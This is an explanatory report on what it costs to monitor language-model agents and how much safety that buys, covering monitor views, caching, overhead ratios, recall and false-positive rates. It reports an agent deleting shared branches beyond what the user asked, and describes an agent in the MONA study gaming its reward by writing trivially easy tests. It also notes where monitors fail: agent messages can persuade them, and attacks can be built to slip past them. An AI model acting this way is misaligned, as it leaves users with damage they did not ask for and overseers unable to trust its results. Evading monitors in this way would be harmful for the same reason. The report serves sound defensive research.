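# Measuring the cost of monitoring AI agents against the safety it buys

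## What an agent monitor does and why its cost matters

A language-model agent is a program that has a language model work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent monitor is a second system, usually another language model, that reads what the agent did and scores how likely those actions are to be harmful. Companies run monitors because agents now delete files, send data and change live systems without a person approving each step.

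Monitoring takes computing power, can delay the agent, and requires people to investigate at least some of what it flags. Anyone deciding how much monitoring to run needs to know what it costs relative to the agent and how much safety it provides for that cost. Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, cite an estimate by OpenAI that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers.

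### The agent loop and the monitor

A programmer might ask a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The model reads the request and writes a command that lists the branches on the team's server. The surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads. The model then reads all of the text again, including the list, and writes a second command that deletes every branch whose name fits a pattern. This cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of a command.

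Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in the company's coding agent, adapts this case from an internal incident log. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and deletions on a shared server are hard to reverse. The agent went further than the user had asked, but with no hostile aim. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour.

The full record of a run is its trajectory. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on weak monitors for stronger agents, writes it as

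T = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ)),

where aᵢ is the agent's i-th tool action and oᵢ is the output that came back. The branch clean-up has n = 2. A monitor M receives the user's task x and a view T′ of the trajectory, meaning whatever part the designers let it read. It returns a suspicion score s = M(x, T′), and a score above some threshold sends the run to a person.

Designers differ on what the monitor should see. The monitors that Ferrao and Kumar built read the user's messages, the agent's messages and the tool outputs. They leave out the agent's private reasoning, because future models may reason in a form that nobody can read. Anthropic also leaves out the agent's messages and the tool outputs, so its monitor reads only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. The agent's messages might persuade the monitor to approve an action ("the user implicitly agreed to this"), and tool outputs could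 contain hostile instructions from a web page or a file. In the branch example, the monitor would still see the vague request and the delete command, which is enough to detect the mismatch. Anthropic also tried showing the monitor only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Monitors also differ in what they return. The one in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) writes out its reasoning and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Ferrao and Kumar use the probability that the model assigns to "harmful" as opposed to "benign" for the next word as the score, so their monitors write no text.

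What happens after a flag depends on the deployment. The monitor in Claude Code blocks the action, and the agent receives a refusal with a reason in place of the tool's output, then usually finds another route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check for actions that would leave its sandbox, the walled-off area where it may act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and each of those would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model refused seven of them. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

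A flag can also have milder consequences. When one Claude agent returns work it did for another, the monitor reads the helper's full action history, and a flag adds a security warning to the results without discarding them. Human review is one of the more expensive responses, because someone has to read the run and decide what it means.

### Recall and false-positive rate

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A case can be a single action or a whole trajectory. Anthropic tested its monitor on 52 dangerous actions from real employee sessions and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and rounded.

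| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 43 | 9 | 52 |
| Ordinary actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Recall here is 43 out of 52, or 83%, and the false-positive rate is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. The recall figure is rough because two more misses would have lowered it by about four percentage points.

Even a 0.4% false-positive rate adds up over a long run. If errors were random, an agent making 100 checked calls would be wrongly blocked at least once about a third of the time (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). In Claude Code, a false block typically means a retry, which is tolerable. False positives are a much bigger problem where every flag goes to a human reviewer, and *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* treats high false-positive rates as impractical for this reason. *Back to Basics* defines a good monitor as the one with the highest recall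 that stays within the false-positive rate reviewers can handle.

### Reading tokens and writing tokens

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $8 per million tokens read and five times as much, $40, per million written for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the model of that name.

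A model reads all its input tokens in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but it writes one token at a time, and the chip then spends most of its time fetching data from memory (*The Cost of Context*, 2026). Each new token takes another run of the full model (*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, 2026). A monitor that writes a 400-token rationale therefore needs about 400 sequential runs after reading its input, while one that returns only a probability needs no further runs.

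Ferrao and Kumar measured how much longer a monitor takes when it writes a rationale before giving a score. They ran two open models, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, on 96 agent trajectories averaging 12,430 tokens, using one type of chip and processing one request at a time. With scores only, the smaller model finished the set in 11.6 seconds and the larger in 54.9 seconds. When the models first wrote a rationale, averaging about 400 tokens, the times rose about tenfold, to 118 and 533 seconds.

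The difference in price was far smaller. On a 9-billion-parameter model at hosted prices, Ferrao and Kumar put 1,000 evaluations at $0.947 without a rationale and $1.005 with one, an increase of about 6%. (The rationale did not make that model more accurate, though it was a small model that had not been trained as a monitor.) Fetching the model's weights from memory is the slow part of generating text, but a commercial provider does it once for many customers at a time, so each pays for only a share of it. The input is also much longer than the output. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) makes the general point that when inputs are long, reading them can account for most of the cost of a verdict, in which case a shorter output saves little.

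So a short rationale on a long trajectory mostly adds time, not expense. The exception is when the monitor has already read nearly all of the text, because providers can store the work of an earlier reading and charge much less to reuse it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the reuse price is $0.40 per million tokens. At that model's prices, a first reading of 12,430 tokens costs about 10 cents and a 457-token rationale about 2 cents. If the whole reading comes from storage, it costs half a cent, and the rationale makes up most of the bill.

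### Before an action, after a run, and during training

Only a check before an action could have saved the branches, but this kind of check is also the most demanding because the agent waits for the verdict every time. Ferrao and Kumar found that checking before each tool call, with a fresh reading each time, required processing 12.1 times as many tokens as checking once per trajectory. Products therefore limit what they check. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without a check. For the remaining actions, the monitor first produces a single yes-or-no token and writes out its reasoning only after a "yes". This is called a cascade.

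The usual alternative to such a check is a person clicking "approve", and people seem to do this badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers probably took less care because they were not working on their own code, but the gap is very wide. In August 2026, Anthropic made the check the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans and stopped charging those customers for the monitor's tokens, so it now bears that cost itself.

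Review after a run needs only one reading of the trajectory and does not delay the agent. It comes too late to prevent harm in that run, though it can limit what follows. The reviewer also has more evidence than a check before an action would, because the later steps show what the earlier ones were for. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text game in which an agent must put a heated mug in a cabinet. A model called JEV, which returns scores and no text, rated how much each action had helped. Given only the steps up to the action, JEV scored putting the cold mug in the cabinet at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76. These scores measure usefulness, and the example does not show whether judgements of harm improve as much.

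Training is the third place where a monitor runs, and people there often call it a judge. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward usually depends on the outcome of the whole attempt, so an agent can learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this behavior in *MONA*. Their agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward went up, but its code did badly on a proper set of tests it had not written.

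*MONA*'s remedy is to reward each step separately. The agent maximises r_I + r_A for the current action only, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Reward from the second step does not count towards the first, so the agent no longer gains from making the tests easy. However, the overseer must judge every step of every training attempt. Farquhar and colleagues did not think the systems of early 2025 needed this method and advised more monitoring first, but they expected monitoring alone to be insufficient for much more capable agents.

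Step-by-step judging can be very cheap. Liu and colleagues had JEV score every action while they trained small models on the same text game. One training run had 150 rounds of 16 tasks with 8 attempts each, or 19,200 attempts of up to 30 actions. JEV's scores cost $30.07 for that run and between $22 and $27 for three others. Adding them to the outcome reward raised the smaller model's success rate to 82.9%, compared with 72.8% for outcome rewards alone.

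That result does not apply directly to *MONA*. JEV did best when its input included the outcome of each attempt, but Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that depends on real outcomes, because the cheating came back when they tried a version of it. JEV's scores still raised success to between 78% and 79% when its input ended at the action, so a cheap judge is probably of some use even without outcomes.

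Waiting for a judge's verdicts also slows training. *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of judges for agents that operate a computer's screen, found that this waiting made up most of the overhead outside the agent's and environment's own running time. The small bills depend on a low price per token. JEV cost $0.042 per million tokens read and nothing for output, so $30.07 paid for about 716 million tokens. At the $8 per million that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their strongest models, reading the same amount would have cost about $5,700 without any discount for stored text.

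## Monitoring cost as a fraction of agent cost

The overhead ratio is the cost of monitoring an agent divided by the cost of running it. If a company spends $100 running agents and $20 on the monitor that reads their work, the ratio is 20%. Ferrao and Kumar cite OpenAI's estimate of about 20% for its own monitoring.

This definition doesn't specify what to count as cost or how much of a company's computing to include in the denominator. In the example below, the cost of a monitor that reads everything once is 4% of the agent's cost when measured in tokens, 20% in dollars and 100% in arithmetic operations.

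### Which agent costs to divide by

OpenAI's figure is the cost of monitoring as a share of the cost of the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating it. Suppose a company spends $100 on monitored inference, $100 on unmonitored inference, and $300 on updating its models' weights during training. If its monitor costs $20, that is 20% of the cost of monitored inference, 10% of the cost of all inference, and 4% of the cost of inference and weight updates together.

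For someone deciding whether to monitor one more agent, it is useful to divide monitoring cost by the cost of the monitored inference, because that ratio predicts the added cost. Monitoring cost as a share of all inference spending is better for judging the burden on a company's budget. But that share also falls when the company monitors less, so a low figure might only mean that most agents are unmonitored.

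The ratio looks even smaller in training, because a reinforcement-learning run spends compute on updating the model's weights as well as on generating the agent's attempts. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a weight update takes about six. If every token goes through one update, generation accounts for a quarter of the run's arithmetic, so a monitor that uses 20% as much arithmetic as generation adds 5% to the run. The share of chip time is probably higher than 5%, because generating text uses chips inefficiently.

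### A formula for the monitor's bill

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for the cost of monitoring one trajectory. They tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts, and they describe every monitor by its view, its scoring function and its cadence, which is the set of messages at which it runs. The formula is

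Cost = κᵢₙ · Σ ℓ(V(τₜ)) + κₒᵤₜ · Nₛ · Σ ℓ(oₜ),

where both sums run over the messages t in the cadence. The symbols mean the following:

- κᵢₙ and κₒᵤₜ are the prices of reading and writing one token.
- τₜ is the transcript up to message t, and V(τₜ) is the monitor's view of it.
- oₜ is the text that the monitor writes at message t, meaning its rationale and its score.
- ℓ counts tokens.
- Nₛ is the number of times the monitor writes an answer at each check. Sampling several answers and averaging their scores makes the result less noisy.

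The left-hand term is the cost of the monitor's reading, and view and cadence determine how fast it grows. A monitor that looks only at the newest message reads each token at most once, so its reading cost grows in proportion to the length of the transcript. A monitor that looks at the whole transcript so far after every message rereads all the earlier messages each time. With N messages of equal length, it reads (N + 1)/2 times the length of the transcript, so doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the cost. Pramod and colleagues add that real transcripts cost less to monitor than this worst case, since few monitors run at every message and messages differ a lot in length.

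Their own monitors differ in both respects. One reads a single message from the agent at a time. Another reads the full transcript, but only when the agent has produced a message. A third calls a model twice per agent message, first to read the whole transcript and copy out the relevant passages, then to score only those passages. The second call's input costs little, but the first call still incurs the cost of reading the full transcript.

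The cost of writing answers depends on their length and how many the monitor gives per check. Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers per check on the models they ran themselves. In the formula, the number of answers, Nₛ, multiplies only the writing term, which is right if the server reads the transcript once and then writes all five answers. An interface that returns one answer per request would charge for reading the transcript each time.

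Step-by-step reasoning can make the writing term very large. Pramod and colleagues took four prompts and compared each with a version that asks the monitor to reason at length before it gives a score. On a model called Qwen3.6, the reasoning versions wrote 38 to 113 times as many tokens. One prompt went from 235 tokens per transcript to 23,573. At $5 per million tokens, that takes the writing bill from about a tenth of a cent to 12 cents, and the monitor got slightly worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. (On the other model they tried, reasoning did help a little.)

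Monitoring can also cost more without providing any benefit. With the wrong setting, the same model reached its output token limit while still reasoning, before it gave a score. It wrote 13,900 tokens per transcript, up from 3,900, and did no better than chance.

### A 50-step example

Suppose an agent works for 50 steps. At each step it writes 400 tokens and gets back 600 tokens of tool output, so the transcript grows by 1,000 tokens a step and ends at 50,000. Reading costs $1 per million tokens, and writing costs $5.

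A third, lower price applies to prefix caching, in which the model reuses the stored state of text it has already read. Cached reading costs $0.10 per million tokens here, and it works only when a prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier prompt.

The agent's bill has these parts:

- It writes 20,000 tokens, for $0.10.
- It reads 30,000 tokens of tool output for the first time, for $0.03.
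- At every step it rereads all the earlier steps from the cache. That comes to 1,225,000 tokens over the run, for about $0.12.

The total is about $0.25, and nearly half of it pays for rereading cached text. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of what agent runs cost, cites a study called TraceLab in which cached text made up about 59.5% of estimated cost. The agent in this example would reach that share at nearly 80 steps, so its proportions are realistic.

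The monitor in this example has the same prices as the agent and returns only a score. It can reread the whole transcript at every step, with or without caching, or it can read each token only once. To read each token once, it can either check the whole transcript at the end or check each step on its own as it happens.

| Monitor | Tokens read at full price | Tokens read from cache | Cost | Overhead ratio | Ratio if ten times cheaper per token |
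|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads everything, no caching | 1,275,000 | 0 | $1.275 | 505% | 50% |
| Rereads everything, with caching | 50,000 | 1,225,000 | $0.173 | 68% | 7% |
| Reads each token once | 50,000 | 0 | $0.050 | 20% | 2% |

Without caching, a monitor costs five times as much as the agent it monitors, even if the monitor produces no output. The agent rereads just as much text, but caching cuts the price of that text to a tenth. The monitor needs its own cache because the agent's was computed by a different model, or at least follows a different system prompt.

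If the monitor writes a 200-token rationale at every step, it writes 10,000 more tokens. These cost $0.05, which raises monitoring cost as a share of agent cost by about 20 percentage points. Averaging five such rationales at each step would add about 99 points, while writing a single rationale at the end would add 0.4.

The last column gives the ratios for a monitor that is ten times cheaper per token, as a much smaller model might be. At that price, the rationale adds only two percentage points. Reading each token only once can save more than switching to a cheaper model. The cheap monitor without caching costs 50% as much as the agent, while the expensive monitor that reads each token once costs 20%.

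The ratio alone therefore gives little information about the monitor. A ratio of 20%, such as OpenAI's, could come from a monitor at the agent's prices that reads everything once, one at 30% of the agent's prices that rereads everything from a cache at every step, or one at 4% of the agent's prices that rereads everything at every step without a cache.

Having the monitor read less (its view) or run less often (its cadence) reduces the cost, as the formula predicts. If the monitor reads only what the agent wrote and skips the tool outputs, it reads 400 of every 1,000 tokens, and the ratios fall from 505% to 202%, from 68% to 27%, and from 20% to 8%. If the monitor reads everything but runs only at every fifth step, the ratio is 109% without caching and 29% with it. However, the agent can then take up to five steps before the monitor checks them.

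Length changes the ratios too, and not all in the same direction.

| Steps | Agent's cost | Rereads, no caching | Rereads, with caching | Reads once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.03 | 180% | 48% | 33% |
| 50 | $0.25 | 505% | 68% | 20% |
| 200 | $2.51 | 801% | 87% | 8% |

On very long runs, nearly all of the agent's cost comes from rereading cached tokens. The cost of a monitor that also rereads from a cache at the same prices therefore approaches 100% of the agent's. Without caching, it approaches 1,000%, because full-price reading costs ten times as much as cached reading. A monitor that reads each token only once costs a shrinking fraction of what the agent does. The cost gap between a well-designed monitor and a wasteful one should therefore widen as agents take on longer tasks.

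The exact numbers depend on the price list. GPT-6.2 Astra has a steeper cache discount, with cached reading at a twentieth of the full price. At its prices, the 50-step agent costs $1.53, and the ratios are 667%, 58% and 26%.

### Tokens, arithmetic, dollars and delay

All the ratios so far are in dollars. For the same three monitors, the ratios are quite different in other units. In the table below, tokens include cached ones, and arithmetic means one pass through the model for each uncached token. This ignores the extra work of relating each new token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text. The monitor is the same size as the agent.

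| Monitor | Tokens | Arithmetic | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads everything, no caching | 100% | 2,550% | 505% |
| Rereads everything, with caching | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Reads each token once | 4% | 100% | 20% |

Raw token counts are the worst guide to monitoring cost because they don't distinguish cached from uncached reading, or written tokens from read ones. The 200-token rationale adds less than 1% in tokens, but about 20 percentage points in both computation and dollars. It adds even more in time. The monitor writes half as many tokens as the agent, so if both write at the same speed and the agent waits for each verdict, the rationales increase the time spent writing by 50%.

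Liu and Li also warn that raw token counts understate what agents cost. Tool calls add text, such as descriptions of the available tools. Long transcripts also take up memory on the chip and slow the run down, regardless of the token bill. Liu and Li record resources, money and risk separately for every event in a run because none can be predicted from the others. For example, a command that deletes data is risky but uses very few tokens.

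Measuring cost in dollars also has problems, because the result depends on how the hardware is rented and used. Ferrao and Kumar priced their monitors, a family of small models called Gleipnir, by the hourly rent of one chip, which was $7.99 on demand and $3.44 with a long-term contract. For the same work, the larger monitor was 229 times cheaper than the strongest monitor they compared it with at the on-demand price, and 532 times cheaper at the contract price. Both figures assume that the chip is always busy, and if it were idle half the time, each check would cost twice as much.

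Early overhead figures came from a simpler setting than agents. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al.) reported an overhead of 23.7% for guarding a chat model with two classifiers, one that read the user's prompt and one that read the answer as the model wrote it. Token counts are good enough for estimating overhead in this case, since neither classifier has to keep rereading a growing transcript. Each model's cost is the number of tokens it handles times its cost per token, and the overhead is the classifiers' total cost divided by the chat model's. With a 1,000-token prompt, a 400-token answer and the prices of the 50-step example, the chat model costs 0.3 cents. Two classifiers at a quarter of the reading price would cost 0.035 cents in total, or 12%. For agents, the same calculation is badly wrong unless it counts cached and uncached reading separately.

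### What caching saves in practice

Providers list prices for cached text, but those prices don't show how much time caching saves. Ferrao and Kumar measured the time saved for both sizes of Gleipnir on their 96 trajectories, with a check before each of the 1,882 actions that called a tool.

| | One check per trajectory | Every action, no caching | Every action, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters: time | 5.8 s | 74.1 s | 39.9 s |
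| 4 billion: cost per 1,000 trajectories | $0.13 | $1.71 | $0.92 |
| 27 billion parameters: time | 23.4 s | 285.7 s | 77.3 s |
| 27 billion: cost per 1,000 trajectories | $0.54 | $6.61 | $1.79 |

Caching made the larger monitor 3.7 times faster and the smaller one 1.9 times faster. Between 87% and 88% of the tokens came from the cache, so the checks would have run about eight times faster if only the uncached tokens took time to process. The speedup was smaller because every request also takes some fixed time, however little new text it contains. A cached check still took 41 milliseconds on the larger model and 21 on the smaller one. The fixed time matters more for faster models because their uncached checks are already short, and the smaller model needed only 48 milliseconds to read a typical trajectory from scratch.

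On longer runs, the speedup from caching is closer to what would be expected from the token counts. Ferrao and Kumar also joined several trajectories into one session of about a million tokens with 598 checks. The smaller monitor took 595 seconds with caching. They estimate it would have taken 7,665 seconds without caching, almost 13 times as long.

These absolute costs can be converted into a rough fraction of the agent's cost. The trajectories averaged 12,430 tokens and about 20 checks. Producing an average trajectory in 20 equal steps would cost about 31 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, if the agent wrote 40% of the tokens itself. Checking every action with the larger Gleipnir monitor would add about 0.6% with caching and 2.2% without. Those are very low figures for a check before every action, though the monitor misses many attacks that people designed to evade it. They also assume that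 the monitor's chip is kept busy. If it were in use only a tenth of the time, the 0.6% would become 6%.

Which monitor is cheaper can depend on how often it runs, because not every monitor can use a cache. In most language models, the state computed for a token depends only on the text before it, so it stays valid when the transcript grows. In Perplexity's pplx-decider, another model that returns a verdict without writing text, the state also depends on the text after the token, so each new step forces the model to reprocess the whole transcript. For one check per trajectory, pplx-decider is cheaper, at about $0.25 per 1,000 trajectories against $0.54 for the larger Gleipnir on a chip rented on demand. For a check before every action, pplx-decider costs more, at about $3.00 against $1.79.

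Caching requires the server to hold the state of every open transcript in memory. Ferrao and Kumar did not build or test a system that does this for many agents at once. Some monitor designs also unintentionally prevent most caching. If a monitor reads a fresh summary at each step, or only the last few steps, the text changes near the beginning of its prompt. The monitor reads less, but most of what it reads is charged at the full price.

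### A fresh call at every step

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind, which looks for agents that drift away from the user's task. Two setup model calls turn the task into a short profile and a list of things the agent must get done. The monitor then makes one call per step, in which the model reads the task, a summary of progress and recent history, and the current step, and fills in a form with 22 fields, such as whether the step widens the scope of the task. Ordinary code turns the form into scores and decides whether to raise an alarm, at almost no cost.

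Because the monitor reads summaries instead of the full transcript, the cost of its reading should grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the summaries stay short. The cost of its writing is more worrying. He et al. allow up to 1,024 tokens per form and 896 for each setup call. At the prices in the 50-step example, a 1,024-token form costs half a cent, which is the agent's own average cost per step. Most of the fields hold a single label, so a typical form is probably much shorter. At 300 tokens per form, the writing would cost about 30% as much as the agent, which is still more than the cost of reading every token once.

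Reordering the prompt would also be an easy way to save money. In the version He and colleagues print, the long list of rules for filling in the form comes after the text of the current step. Prefix caching only covers the part of a prompt before the first difference, so the provider would charge full price for the rules at every step, even though they never change. If the rules came first, the cache would cover them.

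### Reusing the agent's own computation

A separate monitor reads text that the agent has already read. In principle, much of this work is unnecessary, because the agent's model has already computed an internal state for every token. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DART, a monitor that uses this state. DART is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.

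DART tracks the state of the agent's model, meaning the list of numbers it holds at one layer after the last token it has read. Wang and colleagues used examples of harmful and harmless runs to find a direction in which this state tends to move when a run turns harmful. Whenever new text arrives, such as a tool result, DART measures how far the state has moved in that direction since the start of the run, and flags the run once the total passes a threshold. The measurement is a single dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds up the results.

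On a desktop computer, DART added between 0.14 and 0.56 seconds per monitored step across six models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, took 3.9 seconds for an agent step in which it wrote 256 tokens, so its overhead ratio, measured in time, is between 4% and 14%. Wang and colleagues tried a defence in which a second model simulates what the agent might do next. It took 6.7 seconds per step, or about 170% of the agent's own time.

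Wang and colleagues rightly call their figures an upper bound. Their test version reran the agent's model over the whole transcript at every step, without a cache, instead of using the state the agent had already computed. This was simpler because they did not have to change the software that runs the agent. Nearly all the measured time went into this rereading, while the dot product took about 0.02 milliseconds. A version built into the agent's own software would need to compute only the dot product, so its overhead would be close to zero. DART also needs no second model in memory.

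Only someone who can read the agent's internal state can achieve a figure that low. The company that runs the model can read it, but a customer who rents the model through an interface usually can't. The 4% to 14% also comes from conversations of at most a few thousand tokens. In the test version, the rereading would take longer as the transcript grew.

### What the ratio leaves out

The bill for monitoring doesn't include the time users spend waiting for checks. A cached check of 41 milliseconds before each of 50 steps delays the agent by about two seconds, which hardly anyone would notice. Written rationales take much longer. Ferrao and Kumar timed the 27-billion-parameter model at about 11 milliseconds per written token when it handled one request at a time. At that rate, a 200-token rationale before each of 50 steps would add almost two minutes of waiting.

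Building the monitor also costs money, though perhaps not much. Training the larger Gleipnir model took about 4.5 hours on one chip, or $36 at the on-demand price. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the fees for the stronger model whose verdicts Gleipnir was trained to copy.

Wrongly blocked work can easily cost more than the monitor. When DART flags something, it adds a warning to the agent's context and lets the agent continue. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the share of harmless tasks that the agents agreed to do fell from 93% to 85% with DART switched on. Losing eight harmless runs per hundred wastes about 8% of the agents' cost, which is in the same range as the monitor's measured overhead, and leaves those users without results.

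How the system responds to a flag matters here as much as the flag itself. In one set of flagged runs, where a tool's output contained planted hostile instructions, agents that received the warning still finished 37% to 71% of the users' tasks, depending on the model. When Wang and colleagues forced the agent to stop instead, it finished 0% to 24% of the tasks, but this was safer because no attack succeeded.

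Human review may be the largest cost. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each flagged run, each review costs $5, the same as 20 runs of the 50-step agent. If the monitor flags 1% of runs, review adds an average of 5 cents per run, or 20% of the agent's cost. This doubles the total cost of using a monitor that reads each token once.

Reviewers spend some of that time on runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues made transcripts in which the agent refuses a harmful request just before the first harmful step. With most models, monitors told to judge only the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, because the preparations already looked suspicious. These flags prevent no harm, but a reviewer still has to read the transcripts. Pramod and colleagues compared their monitors at settings that flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.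 At a 10% flag rate and $5 per review, the reviewers would cost twice as much as the agent.

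## How the safety gained is measured

Nobody can directly count the harm a monitor prevents, because that harm never happens. Researchers instead test monitors on trajectories already known to be harmful or harmless. They report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the area under a curve that plots recall against false positives, or the number of attacks that get past the monitor for a given amount of effort. A company deciding whether a monitor is worth its cost would rather know the expected harm prevented, which also depends on how common and serious the harms are.

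### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Lowering a monitor's threshold makes it flag more harmful trajectories and more harmless ones, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. To find recall at a 1% false-positive rate, researchers set the threshold so that 1% of harmless trajectories score above it, then measure the share of harmful trajectories that score above it. Companies choose thresholds in much the same way, starting from the number of flags their reviewers can handle.

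The F1 score, another common summary, combines recall with precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Pramod and colleagues avoid it because precision depends on how common harm is, and test sets contain far more harm than real use does.

A 5% false-positive rate can mean that a monitor flags 5% of harmless calls or 5% of harmless episodes, and the two can be very different. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect when an agent is about to leak information. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. A stricter threshold, which halts at most 5% of the episodes where the agent refuses to leak, caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak.

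The number of false alarms also depends on how often the monitor decides whether to raise an alarm. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of alarms in industrial plants, considers a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. With a 1% false-positive rate, it would raise about 29 false alarms a day. At the same rate, a detector that decides once an hour would raise about one every four days.

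### The area under the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The area under it, called AUC or AUROC, is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful trajectory higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

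AUC requires no choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors. But it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates no company could tolerate. Ferrao and Kumar therefore use pAUROC@20, the average recall over false-positive rates up to 20%. A perfect monitor again scores 1, while random guessing scores 0.1.

Two monitors can have the same AUC and still rank trajectories very differently. Suppose hypothetical monitors A and B both have an AUC of 0.8. Monitor A scores 60% of harmful trajectories above every harmless one and does no better than chance at separating the rest from harmless ones. Monitor B scores a fifth of the harmless trajectories above every harmful one and the other harmless trajectories below every harmful one.

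| | AUC | pAUROC@20 | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.80 | 0.64 | 60% |
| Monitor B | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |

Similarly, in tests by Pramod and colleagues, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same AUC on one task (0.953 and 0.946), but with at most 10% false positives, Gemma's recall was 95% and Haiku's was 55%. Haiku gave each message a single whole-number score from 1 to 10. Flagging scores of 9 and above exceeded the 10% limit on false positives, and flagging only 10s missed almost half the harmful transcripts. Gemma's scores were averages of five answers, which allowed a finer threshold.

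Even pAUROC@20 mostly measures performance at false-positive rates above what a company would accept, since rates up to 1% make up only a twentieth of its range. Ferrao and Kumar report a score of 0.951 for the larger Gleipnir monitor, only 0.055 above pplx-decider. But at a 1% false-positive rate, Gleipnir caught 87.4% of harmful trajectories and pplx-decider 75.9%, so pplx-decider missed nearly twice as many. *Control OSWorld* (2026), which describes a test environment for agents that operate a computer's screen, limits the range to false-positive rates up to 3% and also reports recall at 1%, 3% and 5%.

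Choosing a monitor by AUC can even mean choosing the worse one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), training a probe specifically for false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918. Its recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false positives. (This was an exploratory result, and a version built for 5% did much worse than the original.)

### False alarms when harm is rare

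Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 trajectories, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall catches nine of them. The table compares two false-positive rates, assuming each review costs $5.

| | 1% false positives | 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful trajectories caught | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.09% | 1.8% |
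| Cost of reviewing every flag | about $50,000 | about $2,500 |
| Review cost per harmful trajectory caught | about $5,600 | about $280 |

Ferrao and Kumar report that the larger Gleipnir monitor costs $0.414 per 1,000 evaluations on a chip rented on demand, or $414 for the million. Review would therefore cost about 120 times as much as the monitor's compute at a 1% false-positive rate, and six times as much at 0.05%. Reducing the rate from 1% to 0.9% would save $5,000 in reviews, so a monitor that achieved this would be worth ten times the price. By contrast, the strongest monitor in their comparison would cost about $95,000 for the same million evaluations, more than the reviews.

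The table keeps recall at 90% for both rates, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally catches less. The size of the drop is hard to measure. Ferrao and Kumar cite production classifiers that refuse only 0.05% of traffic, and say that their own benchmarks have too few harmless trajectories to test such rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless trajectories with no false alarms. Pramod and colleagues had 525 harmless transcripts for one kind of attack and 853 for the other.

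Published precision figures also depend on the assumed share of harmful cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. At that share and a 1% false-positive rate, 89% of the example monitor's flags would be correct, instead of 0.09%. None of the models tested met the benchmark's standard for an informative monitor, which is to miss at most 25% of harmful cases and be correct in at least 70% of its flags.

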